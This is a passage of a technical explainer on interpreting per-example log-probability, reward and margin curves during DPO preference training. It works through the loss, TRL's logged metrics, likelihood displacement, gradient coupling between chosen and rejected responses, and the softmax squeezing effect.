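# Reading per-example likelihood curves as diagnostic evidence during alignment training

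## What does preference training record for each example?

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in it. Anyone who can run the model can compute this probability for any text, including text that a person or another model wrote. Because these products are extremely small, software works with their logarithms. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable response.

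In preference training, developers give the model pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred by a judge. They adjust the model to raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's. During training, the software records the probability the model assigns to each answer. Practitioners check the resulting curves for signs of lost alignment, overfitting and bad data. Whether the curves can support these diagnoses depends first on what each curve measures.

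Preference training comes after pretraining on a very large body of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce demonstrations of good answers. SFT on preferred answers provides no information about how they compare with worse ones, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). A preference pair supplies that comparison through a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The smallest example in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for the preference-training tool in its open-source library TRL, has the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue" and the rejected response "green". A person may choose between the responses, but in most popular datasets a strong language model now does. Datasets rarely record how much better the chosen response is, because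 most rely on a single rater or publish only the majority's choice.

### From a preference to a loss

To turn such labels into something a computer can optimise, developers need a model of how preferences arise. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise comparisons. It gives each response a score, or reward, and makes the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

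$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%.

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these scores in two stages. Developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then train the language model to earn high rewards while paying a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. A coefficient, beta, sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss function can replace both stages. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution of the penalised problem. The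 best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

Here Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Write ℓ*(y) for the log-probability of a response under this best model and ℓ_ref(y) for its log-probability under the reference model. Solving for the reward then gives

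$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\ell^{*}(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the software can compute. DPO minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the judge's actual choice:

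$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y_c) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_c)\big] - \beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y_r) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_r)\big]\Big)$$

Here ℓ_θ is the log-probability under the model being trained, y_c is the chosen response, and y_r is the rejected one. The two terms that begin with beta are the implicit rewards of the two responses, and the difference between them is the margin. The software averages the loss over pairs.

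In an ordinary run the trained model starts out identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward and every margin is zero, and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each update pushes the chosen log-probability up and the rejected one down with a shared weight, σ(rejected reward − chosen reward). That weight starts at one half and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, so pairs with a large margin gradually stop influencing the model. The loss doesn't fix the level of either log-probability, so both can fall while the loss improves, provided that the rejected one falls further. A fall in the chosen log-probability under these conditions is called likelihood displacement.

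In the derivation, beta sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Nathan Lambert explains that a model trained with a large beta barely moves, while one trained with a small beta can deviate and over-optimise. Beta also scales the margins in the logs. At a beta of 0.1, the difference between the two log-probabilities must shift by ten to add one point of margin; at 0.5, it must shift by two. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and TRL's default is 0.1. Margins from runs with different betas are therefore comparable only after each is divided by its beta.

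DPO is no longer the main focus at the largest laboratories, but it remains in use. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from the second half of 2025, as models trained with DPO or a close variant. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

### One pair, worked through

For example, the reference model might give the chosen response in a pair a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response −100. After training with a beta of 0.1, these might fall to −130 and −125. The table lists every quantity that matters for this pair and the name TRL logs it under.

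| Quantity | Calculation | Name in TRL | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-probability | trained model, chosen response | `logps/chosen` | −130 |
| Rejected log-probability | trained model, rejected response | `logps/rejected` | −125 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0.1 × (−130 + 120) | `rewards/chosen` | −1.0 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0.1 × (−125 + 100) | `rewards/rejected` | −2.5 |
| Margin | −1.0 + 2.5 | `rewards/margins` | 1.5 |
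| Reward accuracy | is the margin positive? | `rewards/accuracies` | correct |
| Loss | −log σ(1.5) | `loss` | 0.20 |
| Raw gap | −130 + 125 | not logged | −5 |
| Ranking accuracy | is the raw gap zero or more? | not logged | wrong |

The chosen response in this pair has become less likely by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The margin grew only because the rejected response's likelihood fell by a much larger factor. The pair still counts as a success on the standard dashboard, where the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.20 and the margin is comfortably positive.

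The two accuracy measures disagree because they use different baselines. Reward accuracy measures whether the chosen response has gained on the rejected one since the start of training. Ranking accuracy, as Chen and colleagues define it, doesn't use the reference model. It counts a pair as correct if the trained model assigns the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. In the example, the chosen response started 20 units behind and is now 5 behind. At a beta of 0.1, that gain of 15 is the margin of 1.5, but drawing level would take a margin of 2.0. If the reference model had ranked the pair correctly, any positive margin would have kept it correct.

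Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more important of the two in practice, since users receive text sampled from the trained model, not from its ratio to the reference model. The argument has force, but ranking accuracy gives only indirect evidence about the text the model will write. A log-probability of −125 corresponds to a probability of roughly one in 10^54, so the model will practically never produce either response word for word. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study how the training algorithms work and do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality.

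The word "reward" can mislead. In *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a 2025 thread on Hugging Face's forum, a newcomer reported chosen rewards rising to 15 and rejected rewards falling to −35, and asked what the numbers meant, since they could not be probabilities. According to the reply, they are scaled differences between two log-probabilities. If the user had kept the default beta of 0.1, the chosen responses had gained 150 units of log-probability and the rejected ones had lost 350. These rewards are not a judge's scores, and a reward of 15 does not mean that a response is good by any outside standard. Because the constant Z(x) cancels, preference data constrain only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so a higher chosen reward on one prompt than on another is not evidence that judges would like that response more.

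TRL also logs `logits/chosen` and `logits/rejected`, which average the raw scores the model produces before converting them into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every raw score at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these two curves can move even when the likelihood of the responses does not.

### Sums, averages and length

The log-probabilities in the example are sums over tokens, as in DPO, which Nathan Lambert explains in the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Every token adds a negative number, so a long response tends to have a lower sum than a short one, regardless of quality. Chosen responses are usually longer than rejected ones, which puts them at a disadvantage, and Chen and colleagues note that this can reduce ranking accuracy.

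Dividing each response's log-likelihood by its number of tokens can change which response ranks first. If the chosen response in the worked pair has 130 tokens and the rejected one has 100, their averages after training are −1.00 and −1.25 per token, so the chosen response ranks first. It also ranked first by this measure in the reference model, at −0.92 against −1.00. The same pair can therefore count as wrong throughout training or right throughout training, depending on whether log-likelihoods are summed or averaged, and a chart's label may not show which was used.

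Subtracting the reference log-probability removes part of the effect of response length. Both models score the same tokens, so the implicit reward starts at zero for a response of any length. During training, however, changes in log-probability still add up across tokens. If training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1, the total falls by 10 for a 100-token response and by 50 for a 500-token response. At a beta of 0.1, their implicit rewards are −1 and −5, although the change per token was the same. Large rewards and margins may therefore come from long responses as well as from strong learning.

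Some methods normalise by length during training. Meng, Xia and Chen, in *SimPO* (2024), drop the reference model and use the average log-probability per token as the reward. They argue that summed log-probabilities would force a model to inflate the probability of longer sequences whenever the chosen response is longer. They also object that DPO optimises a ratio to the reference model during training, while generation depends only on the trained model's likelihood. However, Chen and colleagues observe that nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood, so a ranking by averages may not correspond to anything the model does when it writes. They report rankings by both sums and averages, which seems sensible.

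Training software also offers both sums and per-token averages. TRL has an option, `sigmoid_norm`, that normalises DPO's loss by the token count, and NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL*, the manual for another library, lists an option to average log-probabilities over tokens in the preference loss. TRL's current manual describes `logps/chosen` as the average log-probability assigned to the tokens of the chosen response, which could mean either a per-token average or a batch average of sums. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* stated that DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, while a variant called IPO averages them. The scale of the curve usually shows which was recorded, because for responses of a few hundred tokens, sums run to minus one hundred or lower, while per-token averages stay within a few units of zero. TRL also cuts sequences at 1,024 tokens by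 default and keeps the beginning, so the figure for a long response may leave out its ending.

### Where the responses come from

The source of the responses affects where the curves start. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model in training; off-policy data come from other models, people or much earlier checkpoints. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts responses from a recent checkpoint as on-policy. *P²-DPO* (2026), which proposes a DPO variant for reducing hallucination, uses a much looser definition that includes any response whose probability under the reference model exceeds a small threshold, whoever wrote it.

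A model generally assigns higher probability to its own writing than to others' writing. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) tested this directly on 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Each prompt had two on-policy responses (written by the model) and two off-policy responses (written by others), and the test compared their probabilities across all four pairings. Every initial model tested gave the on-policy response the higher probability more often than not. A log-probability curve that begins very low may therefore reflect text in the dataset that the model didn't write, rather than the training settings.

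Rafailov and colleagues originally proposed sampling two responses from the reference model and having people label them, which makes the data on-policy at the start of training. They recognised that developers would prefer to reuse public datasets, and in that case proposed first fine-tuning on the chosen responses to bring the reference model closer to the data. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to the company's training service, gives similar advice and warns that a sharp mismatch between model and data produces strange behaviour. *P²-DPO* makes the stronger claim that DPO's gradient vanishes for chosen responses the reference model would almost never write, because their implicit reward diverges. This cannot be true at the start of an ordinary run, because the trained and reference probabilities are equal then, so the reward is zero and the weight on the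 pair is one half.

Developers have also moved away from a strict preference for on-policy pairs. According to Lambert, datasets from around the release of Tülu 3 in late 2024 included responses from the model being tuned, so that training would act on text the model was likely to generate. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 instead took chosen responses from an outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. According to Delta Learning, the theory behind that design, the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than who wrote them. Even a fixed set of on-policy pairs becomes off-policy during training, because after the first few hundred updates the model is no longer the one that wrote them. Online methods avoid this by sampling new responses throughout training, but they need a judge to evaluate those responses as training runs.

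### Training pairs, held-out pairs and behaviour

Curves computed on the training pairs show whether the optimiser is working. Training directly updates the model to widen the margin on these pairs, so the margin would grow on many mislabelled pairs too.

Held-out pairs are preference pairs that developers keep out of training and score at intervals with the same formulas. A growing margin on these pairs indicates that the model has learned something that carries over to responses it never trained on. TRL computes held-out curves only if the user turns on evaluation. NVIDIA's library can report several held-out sets under separate names and use the loss on one to decide which checkpoint to keep.

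For both sets of curves, the software scores a recorded response by feeding the model the response's own tokens and reading off the probability of each next one. The model never has to continue from its own words, so neither set of curves can show how an early error would affect the rest of its answer. In behavioural evaluation, the model writes its own responses to new prompts and a judge examines them. Rafailov and colleagues, for instance, asked GPT-4 to choose between their model's answer and a comparison answer, shown in random order, and reported the win rate. NVIDIA and Thinking Machines both treat behavioural evaluation as a separate job after training, with separate tools.

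A reward margin computed on recorded responses is easily mistaken for evidence about the responses a model generates. The earlier version of TRL's manual said that a rising margin meant the model was improving and generating better responses. A few lines later, it showed a sample from a half-billion-parameter model trained with TRL. Asked what Hugging Face was, the model began the same sentence three times and twice put the number of models on the site at over 300,000. One answer from a tiny model proves little about DPO, but the margin could not have exposed this repetition. The current manual no longer contains the advice and now says that DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing rejected responses.

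### Averages and single trajectories

Most dashboards do not show individual examples. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published with DPO returns a loss for each pair and a reward for each response, but training software normally averages these values before logging them. Thinking Machines' guide shows a typical readout from step 50 of a run: 255 pairs, an accuracy of 0.569, a loss of 0.684, a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. The accuracy means that 145 pairs had a positive margin and 110 did not, but the readout does not identify those 110.

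The same readout shows why it helps to check logged values against their definitions. The two rewards differ by 0.0215, about ten times the printed margin of 0.0021. The loss supports the larger figure, because an average margin of 0.0021 cannot produce an average loss below 0.692. The most likely explanation is that the software multiplied by beta, which was 0.1 in the guide's example, one extra time.

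Averaging also makes it unclear whether a dip in a training curve comes from a change in the model or from harder or longer pairs. With TRL's default settings, each device processes eight pairs per step and the trainer logs every ten steps, so each point on the curve summarises 80 pairs per device, and the next point summarises 80 different ones. Logging every pair individually would only partly help, because the default run passes over the data three times and would give only three readings per pair, at irregular intervals.

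To recover a real trajectory, the developer needs a fixed set of pairs, each with a permanent identifier, and has to score them again at every checkpoint of interest. For each pair and checkpoint, the record needs the summed log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the trained model. It needs the two token counts, the two reference log-probabilities, the value of beta and a note of any truncation only once. These numbers are enough to recompute every row of the table above, in sums or in averages. They take up very little storage, and most of the compute goes into running the model over both responses each time. The reference values may already exist, since TRL can compute them before training begins, which Lambert estimates halves peak memory use.

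TRL's `sync_ref_model` setting breaks this scheme if it goes unnoticed. When it is on, TRL blends the trained model into the reference model, by default every 512 steps. This shifts the baseline of every implicit reward mid-run, so a sudden drop in the margin may reflect only the new baseline. Stored log-probabilities from the trained model avoid this problem because the developer can always compare them with the original reference.

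## Why do the chosen and rejected log-probabilities often fall together?

In the worked example, the margin grew even though the chosen response lost 10 units of log-probability, because the rejected response lost 25. Quite different movements would have produced the same margin and the same loss:

| Pattern | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin (beta 0.1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
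| Both rise | −120 to −100 | −100 to −95 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Both fall | −120 to −130 | −100 to −125 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Chosen holds, rejected falls | −120 to −120 | −100 to −115 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

The one remaining combination, in which the chosen log-probability falls and the rejected one rises, would shrink the margin. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) hold that the natural goal after supervised fine-tuning is for the chosen log-probability to stay steady or rise while the rejected one falls, though they don't consider this the best outcome in every case.

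The pattern a developer should want depends on the data. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that chosen responses written by a person or a stronger model should become more probable, or at least no less probable. In safety training, the rejected responses should become less probable. If both rise, the model has become more likely to produce the unsafe answer, and the margin doesn't show this. When both responses come from a model still in training, as in the original RLHF procedure, it isn't obvious whether their probabilities should rise or fall.

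The chosen and rejected log-probabilities can rise together as well as fall together. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with paired summaries, and computed both log-probabilities on the evaluation set over 5,000 steps. Both trended upwards for Mistral 7B, especially towards the end, and downwards for Llama-3 8B. For each model, the margin widened and the two curves rose and dipped almost in step. Yuan and colleagues do not name the loss in the figure's caption. In their comparison of nine losses, DPO tended to lower both log-probabilities for Mistral 7B on the same dataset, so the upward trend is not a fixed property of that model.

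### How an update on one response moves the other

The lockstep follows from the way DPO updates the model. The gradient of a log-probability lists, for every parameter, how fast the log-probability changes as that parameter changes. Write g_c for the gradient of the chosen log-probability and g_r for that of the rejected one. A plain gradient step on one pair moves the parameters by w(g_c − g_r), where w combines the learning rate, beta and the weight that both responses share. For a small step, the change in each log-probability is the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

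$$\Delta \ell_\theta(y_c) \approx w\,\big(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r\big)$$

$$\Delta \ell_\theta(y_r) \approx w\,\big(g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

The squared length of g_c captures how training on the chosen response makes that response more probable. The inner product g_c · g_r couples the two responses. It is large and positive when the parameter changes that raise one response's probability also raise the other's, so lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement.

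Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the gap between the two log-probabilities, w‖g_c − g_r‖². A squared length cannot be negative, so a small enough step on a pair never narrows that pair's gap, though either log-probability can still rise or fall.

For example, suppose g_c has length 1, g_r has length 1.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The inner product is then 1 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. In units of w, the rates are:

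- chosen: 1 − 1.2 = −0.2
- rejected: 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05
- margin before scaling by beta: −0.2 + 1.05 = +0.85

Both responses lose log-probability while the gap between them widens. If we swap the two lengths, both gain log-probability, the chosen response by 1.05 and the rejected one by 0.2, and the gap widens by the same 0.85. If we keep the original lengths but lower the cosine to 0.5, the chosen response gains 0.25 and the rejected one loses 1.5, which is the pattern most developers hope for.

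With equal weights, the chosen log-probability falls whenever the cosine multiplied by the ratio ‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖ exceeds one. At a ratio of 1.5, any cosine above two thirds is enough. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was larger, which favours a joint fall. The softmax, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, is probably part of the reason the rejected gradient is larger. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is one minus its probability, so a token at 5% has a gradient 19 times as large as a token at 95%. As training makes a rejected response's tokens less probable, the response's gradient tends to grow.

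### The disentanglement band

DPO gives both responses the same weight, but other losses do not. Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore write the weights separately, as d_c and d_r, and ask which ratios between them keep the chosen response from falling while the rejected one does not rise. With ρ for the cosine, and assuming it is positive, the answer is an interval they call the disentanglement band:

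$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_c}{d_r} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|}$$

Both log-probabilities fall when the ratio is below the band and rise when it is above. In the example, the band runs from 1.2 to 1.875, so DPO's ratio of 1 is below it. Giving the chosen response 1.5 times the weight of the rejected one would put the ratio inside the band, with the chosen log-probability changing at a rate of +0.3 and the rejected at −0.45, in units of d_r. Several methods stop the fall by raising this ratio.

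The band narrows as the two gradients align more closely. Its upper edge is 1/ρ² times its lower edge, where ρ is the cosine between the gradients, so the ratio is 1.56 at a cosine of 0.8 and 1.02 at 0.99. When the cosine is zero or negative, any positive weights give the desired pattern.

Chen, Wu and colleagues tracked the band during training on four models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. The cosine was usually positive. On Pythia-2.8B, the likelihoods of both responses often fell in DPO runs, while runs with CPO, a variant that adds a reward for the chosen response's likelihood, could drift above the band so that both rose. Runs with losses that treat the two responses separately stayed inside the band more often, but one of these losses, DDRO, left it on Pythia-2.8B. The form of the loss alone therefore does not determine whether the two likelihoods rise or fall together.

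A developer cannot compute the band from ordinary training logs, because it requires the gradient lengths of both responses and the angle between them. Computing these across all the parameters takes a lot of compute. Chen, Wu and colleagues used gradients from the output layer alone, which on Mistral-7B gave a band similar in width and trend to the one from all the parameters. Without such measurements, a developer who sees both curves fall can tell that the run is below the band, but not whether the cause is a high cosine or an oversized rejected gradient.

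The condition also holds only when it is measured, so a run can start below the band and enter it later. More importantly, the derivation covers a plain gradient step on a single pair, while real training uses batches and optimisers that rescale each parameter's update. Each pair also takes part directly in only a few updates, so most of the movement in its curve comes from updates on other pairs, through the same kind of inner product. Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore use the equations to work out directions of change rather than exact trajectories.

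### Why similar wording strengthens the coupling

Chosen and rejected responses often share much of their text. Yuan and colleagues analysed the simplest case, in which two responses are identical except for one token in the middle. The effect of an update then differs by position:

- Before the difference, both responses have the same tokens in the same context. Their gradients are identical and cancel, so nothing changes.
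- At the difference, the chosen token gains probability and the rejected token loses it.
- After the difference, the tokens match again but their contexts do not. Under the assumption below, the chosen response loses probability at each of these positions.

The last of these results is the surprising one. It assumes that the shared token is at least as probable after the chosen context as after the rejected one, and that every other token is at most as probable. Suppose the shared token has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen context and 0.6 after the rejected one. The chosen response pushes the token's raw score up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the rejected response pushes it down by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the model treats the two contexts as nearly the same, the net push is −0.3, and the token becomes less probable in both responses. Each further shared token adds to the decrease, so a long common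 ending can outweigh the gain at the one token that differs. How much the two pushes interfere depends on both the words and the similarity of the model's hidden embeddings, its internal representations of the two contexts.

To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label tweets as positive or negative, varying the wording around the label. The rejected response always gave the wrong label. When the whole response was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen log-probability rose. With "Positive sentiment" it fell, and with "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" it fell further. The cosine between the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities followed the same order. It soon turned negative for the single word, and was positive and largest for the longest response. At the token level, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing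 directions, while those for some of the tokens shared by both responses were almost parallel.

The ordering supports the explanation, but in both tests with extra words, the chosen log-probability fell even though the measured gradients satisfied the condition for it to rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. The inner product is therefore more reliable for ranking pairs by how strongly they are affected than for predicting whether a given pair's chosen log-probability will fall.

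The summed log-probability of a response can therefore mislead about the part that matters. If two answers differ only in a final number or a single label, the chosen answer's total can fall even when the log-probability of that token rises. Token-level logs would show this, but the usual logs record only the sum.

### Why some fall is expected on average

A separate argument predicts a fall without looking at individual pairs at all. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, consider the average implicit reward over responses sampled from the reference model. Simple algebra gives

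$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta\big(\ell_\theta(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)\Big] = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The KL divergence on the right measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the average on the left must be negative once training has changed the model.

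Even successful training can lower the average log-probability of responses sampled from the reference model, because probabilities must sum to one and the losses outweigh the gains on a log scale. Suppose there are only two possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the log-probability of one rises by 0.47 and that of the other falls by 0.92. The reference model would produce each response half the time, so the average change is −0.22.

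The argument applies to chosen responses if they resemble samples from the reference model, which is roughly true when that model has first been fine-tuned on them, as is usual. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues conclude that the chosen log-probability should decrease in this setting. They trained Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR with and without the fine-tuning stage. When they included it, the implicit rewards of both responses declined while the margin between them grew. The average reward showed little trend when they skipped it, and the chosen rewards stayed above zero.

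The argument has several limits:

- It concerns an average. It permits any single response, or any one group of responses, to rise.
- It does not apply to chosen responses that the reference model would rarely write, such as answers from a much stronger model on which nobody fine-tuned it. Even after fine-tuning, the reference model only approximates the source of those responses.
- It does not strictly apply to chosen responses that a judge picked from the reference model's own samples. The samples as a whole must fall on average, but the judge's favourites are not a random selection from them and may rise.

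This argument does not make every fall harmless. The average fall equals the drift from the reference model, so a drop of 40 units is evidence of a much larger departure than a drop of 2. The KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance the parameters have moved, so it barely changes at first. A steep fall in the first few updates therefore needs another explanation, such as the coupling between gradients. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also noted that DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of responses outside it, and that this could cause overfitting.

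### Where the probability goes

If the chosen and rejected responses both become less probable, other responses must become more probable. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute this shift to a property of the softmax that they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an output that was already unlikely, most of the probability moves to the output that was already the most likely.

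Suppose a model with a four-token vocabulary gives the tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training takes one unit step against the last token. The step lowers that token's raw score by 0.99. It also raises every other score by that token's current probability, so the scores rise by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09, and the most likely token gets the largest increase. The table shows the probabilities after applying the softmax to the new scores, with a step against the most likely token for comparison.

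| Token | Before | After a step against token 4 | After a step against token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Penalising the least likely token raises the probability of the most likely token by 0.103. Only 0.008 of this comes from the penalised token, because its probability was already very low. The other 0.095 comes from tokens 2 and 3, which training did not target. If one of them belonged to a good answer, the penalty has made that answer less likely. Penalising the most likely token instead raises the probability of all three alternatives.

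Ren and Sutherland prove two parts of this for a simple classifier with a softmax output. The penalised output always loses probability, and the most likely of the other outputs always gains it. The squeeze also tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated and when the penalised output is less likely. Both conditions are common in off-policy DPO, since the rejected responses may have low probability under the model from the start. With on-policy data, the rejected responses are more likely to come from the high-probability region, as in the last column of the table.

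The example leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. When the chosen and rejected tokens occur in the same context, the upward and downward pushes cancel for every other token, and the squeeze disappears at that position. This is consistent with the single-word tweet labels, where the chosen response rose. After two responses diverge, their contexts differ and the pushes cancel only partly. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar, but they leave analyzing the interaction in detail to later work.

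### Following responses that training never used

To look for the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of a wider set of probe responses, including ChatGPT's paraphrases of the chosen and rejected responses, preferred answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences, and the words of the chosen response in random order.

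In the supervised fine-tuning baseline, the log-probability of the chosen response rose throughout. The log-probabilities of related responses rose at first and then fell, while those of scrambled sentences fell from the start. Training on the chosen response thus initially makes similar text more likely, but later makes it less likely as the model concentrates on the exact wording.

Under DPO, the probe responses fell. Their order was still informative:

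- The chosen response fell more slowly than its own paraphrases.
- The rejected response fell faster than its own paraphrases.
- Paraphrases of the chosen response fell more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one.

The model had therefore learned something about the preference beyond the recorded wording, even though every curve fell. In several models, the chosen log-probability rose briefly before it declined, so short and long runs on the same data can show opposite trends.

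The lost probability moved to tokens that were already likely. At each position of the chosen response, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next token, then summed the log-probabilities of these tokens. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the chosen log-probability from −130 to −90. Each of these top tokens is predicted from the recorded text, not from the previous top token, so together they do not form an answer that the model would write. The increase shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated, but not whether its answers became better or worse. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such concentration makes repeated phrases more likely in generated text.

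In DPO runs that followed zero, one and ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning, the log-probabilities of the probe responses fell faster after longer fine-tuning. The squeezing account predicts this, because longer fine-tuning concentrates the distribution and leaves the rejected responses in a less probable region. The averaging argument also predicts a fall after fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so a fall alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The rise in the log-probabilities of the favourite tokens is more specific evidence for squeezing.

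Ren and Sutherland also tried to weaken the effect directly. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the later penalty would act on text the model already found probable. The favourite tokens then lost probability at the start of DPO, and the other responses declined more slowly than in the usual procedure. They compared the two procedures on 1,000 test prompts from Anthropic-HH, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku as judges:

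| Epochs of DPO | Win rate over the usual procedure, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate over the usual procedure, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The squeezing account predicts the reversal after DPO. But the reversal does not prove that squeezing caused the damage, because the altered fine-tuning stage also trained the model on twice as many responses. The comparison also left out degenerate answers, and the two judges disagreed considerably about the size of the gain.

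### Curvature and the speed of the squeeze

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends the squeezing analysis from the direction of the changes to their speed. The analysis starts from the residual, the difference between the model's probabilities and a distribution that puts all the probability on the token in question. Ordinary training shrinks the residual, but penalizing the token makes it grow. The growth is fastest in the directions where the loss has the highest curvature, which are those where the gradient changes most quickly as the raw scores move.

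With only two tokens, there is a single direction to consider. If their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the curvature is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A step of size 0.1 against the less likely token multiplies the residual by about 1.042 and raises the more likely token's probability from 0.70 to about 0.73. The larger residual makes the next push larger, so a penalty can keep strengthening itself when nothing limits it. DPO limits this somewhat because its shared weight shrinks as the margin grows.

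Luo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a three-class classifier. They trained it on class 0 for ten epochs, to imitate supervised fine-tuning, and then penalised class 1. Classes 1 and 2 both lost probability, and only class 0 gained. They also tracked the likelihoods of the chosen, rejected and most confident responses for GPT-2 on web-based question-answering comparisons and for Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR. A curvature-based correction raised the likelihood of the chosen response, slowed the fall for the rejected one and stopped the growth for the most confident one, as their equations predicted.

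The equations describe a model in which only the output layer learns. Real fine-tuning also changes the internal features, so the tests on GPT-2 and Pythia matter more than the algebra for judging whether curvature is relevant. Luo and colleagues also use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably, which can confuse someone reading the curves. Standard logs show a fall in the chosen log-probability. A shift towards the model's most likely output is one possible cause, but confirming it requires a record of that output.

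### The 3D-properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, explain the same curves differently. They describe how the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing that response, and probability disperses to responses outside the dataset. Their argument begins with the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to each response's probability, not its log-probability. The size of the rejected derivative divided by that of the chosen one equals the chosen probability divided by the rejected probability. If beta is below one, then as the rejected probability approaches zero, the rejected derivative goes to infinity in size and the chosen one goes to zero.

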